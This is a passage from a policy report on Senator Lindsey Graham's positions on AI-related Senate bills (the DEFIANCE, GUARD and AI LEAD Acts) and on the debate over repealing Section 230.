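Three other Senate bills addressed AI by name. Graham cosponsored one, voted for another in committee and did not cosponsor the third.

Graham is listed as the first of eight cosponsors of the DEFIANCE Act, Durbin's bill on sexual deepfakes (U.S. Senate, *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would let victims sue individuals who knowingly produce or distribute such images without consent, who solicit and receive them, or who possess them with intent to distribute them, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham, Reps. Ocasio-Cortez & Lee Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*.

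The classmate in the example above could sue the boy under this bill. The bill targets the person who misuses the technology, much as Graham put the owner "on the hook" in his remark about driverless cars. That may help explain why Durbin and Graham could announce an AI company's endorsement. This focus also limits what a victim can recover, since a teenager has little money and an anonymous stranger may be impossible to find.

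Durbin introduced the 2025 version of the DEFIANCE Act on 21 May, the day before the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would not have affected the bill, which would create a federal right to sue. Graham's support for the bill is therefore consistent with favoring national rules for AI, at least on this subject. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 and again in January 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee later described it as awaiting action in the House.

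Senator Josh Hawley sponsored the GUARD Act to ban companies from offering minors "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a personal relationship. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human and not a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

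Graham was not among the 19 cosponsors listed when Grassley reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). But he had voted for it on 30 April, when the committee approved it 22–0. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) marks several senators as voting by proxy, but not Graham. His vote shows that he was willing to ban one kind of AI product for one group of users, with criminal penalties for the company, though a unanimous vote can't show how strongly he felt. Such a ban is much stricter than requiring a company to pay damages after an accident.

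The AI LEAD Act went most directly to the question Graham had put to Altman in 2023, whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue. Durbin and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in four situations:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care in the design;
- it gave inadequate instructions or warnings;
- it broke an express promise about the product;
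- it sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists only Durbin and Hawley as original sponsors. Welch and Angus King, an independent from Maine, joined in March 2026. In August, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still showed the bill at its first stage, without Graham as a sponsor. This is only slight evidence that he opposed it, because 95 other senators had not signed either. Still, he had worked closely with Durbin and Hawley on Section 230, and their bill would do to AI companies what he wanted to do to social media companies.

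The AI LEAD Act would also have fitted Graham's call for national standards reasonably well. The law firm Leake & Andersson noted in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the act would override state laws only where they conflict with it. States could therefore have kept some of their own rules, which might not have satisfied Graham, who thought that differing rules would "drive everybody crazy".

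### Objections to repeal, and the bill in 2026

Even groups that wanted to change Section 230 had doubts about abolishing it. Issue One welcomed Graham's bill but called for "targeted and surgical reform". In the group's press release, Dick Gephardt, a former Democratic leader in the House, called his vote for Section 230 one of his most regrettable, but he wanted a new version that would protect speech.

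Experts warned that the risk of lawsuits could affect speech in one of two ways, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Companies might delete anything that could lead to a claim, including true accusations against powerful people, or they might stop moderating in the hope that they cannot be blamed for posts they never look at. Moderation had created legal risk before Section 230. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year in response.

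Thom Tillis had raised a different objection at the January 2024 hearing, saying that if Congress drove American companies out of business, "the evil people will find another way to get to these ...". He had just found a dozen foreign platforms online, ten in China and two in Russia.

The sponsors' replies differed. Klobuchar argued that people should be able to sue a platform as they can sue over "nearly any other product". This is persuasive for a badly designed app, but less so for a website that hosts millions of other people's opinions. Blackburn argued that repeal would "restore true freedom of speech" because companies had used Section 230 to censor conservatives. Repeal would remove a protection for companies that take posts down, but it would also give them a new reason to do so, and the First Amendment would still protect many of their choices about what to publish. Blumenthal's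 answer was the most convincing, because if repeal was a threat meant to produce a compromise, the compromise could include the protections for speech that Issue One wanted. That would also mean the bill's text was not quite what some of its sponsors hoped to pass.

On 4 February 2026, lawmakers and parents held a press conference to push for changes to Section 230 (Worcester, 2026), but the vote that Graham had requested did not take place that month. Cruz's committee held a hearing on 18 March to mark the law's thirtieth anniversary. In an introduction to the hearing's transcript, Lima-Strong (2026) described the debate in Congress as "endlessly stuck in the mud".

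The bill had still not reached the floor when Durbin and Hawley held another press conference after the New Mexico verdict. When the Medill News Service asked Blumenthal about the bill's chances in committee, he said he would like to see a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which had "even stronger bipartisan support" and would leave Section 230 in place. A Senate committee approved that act unanimously in August, less than four weeks after Graham's death, although the House had passed a different version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Graham's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.
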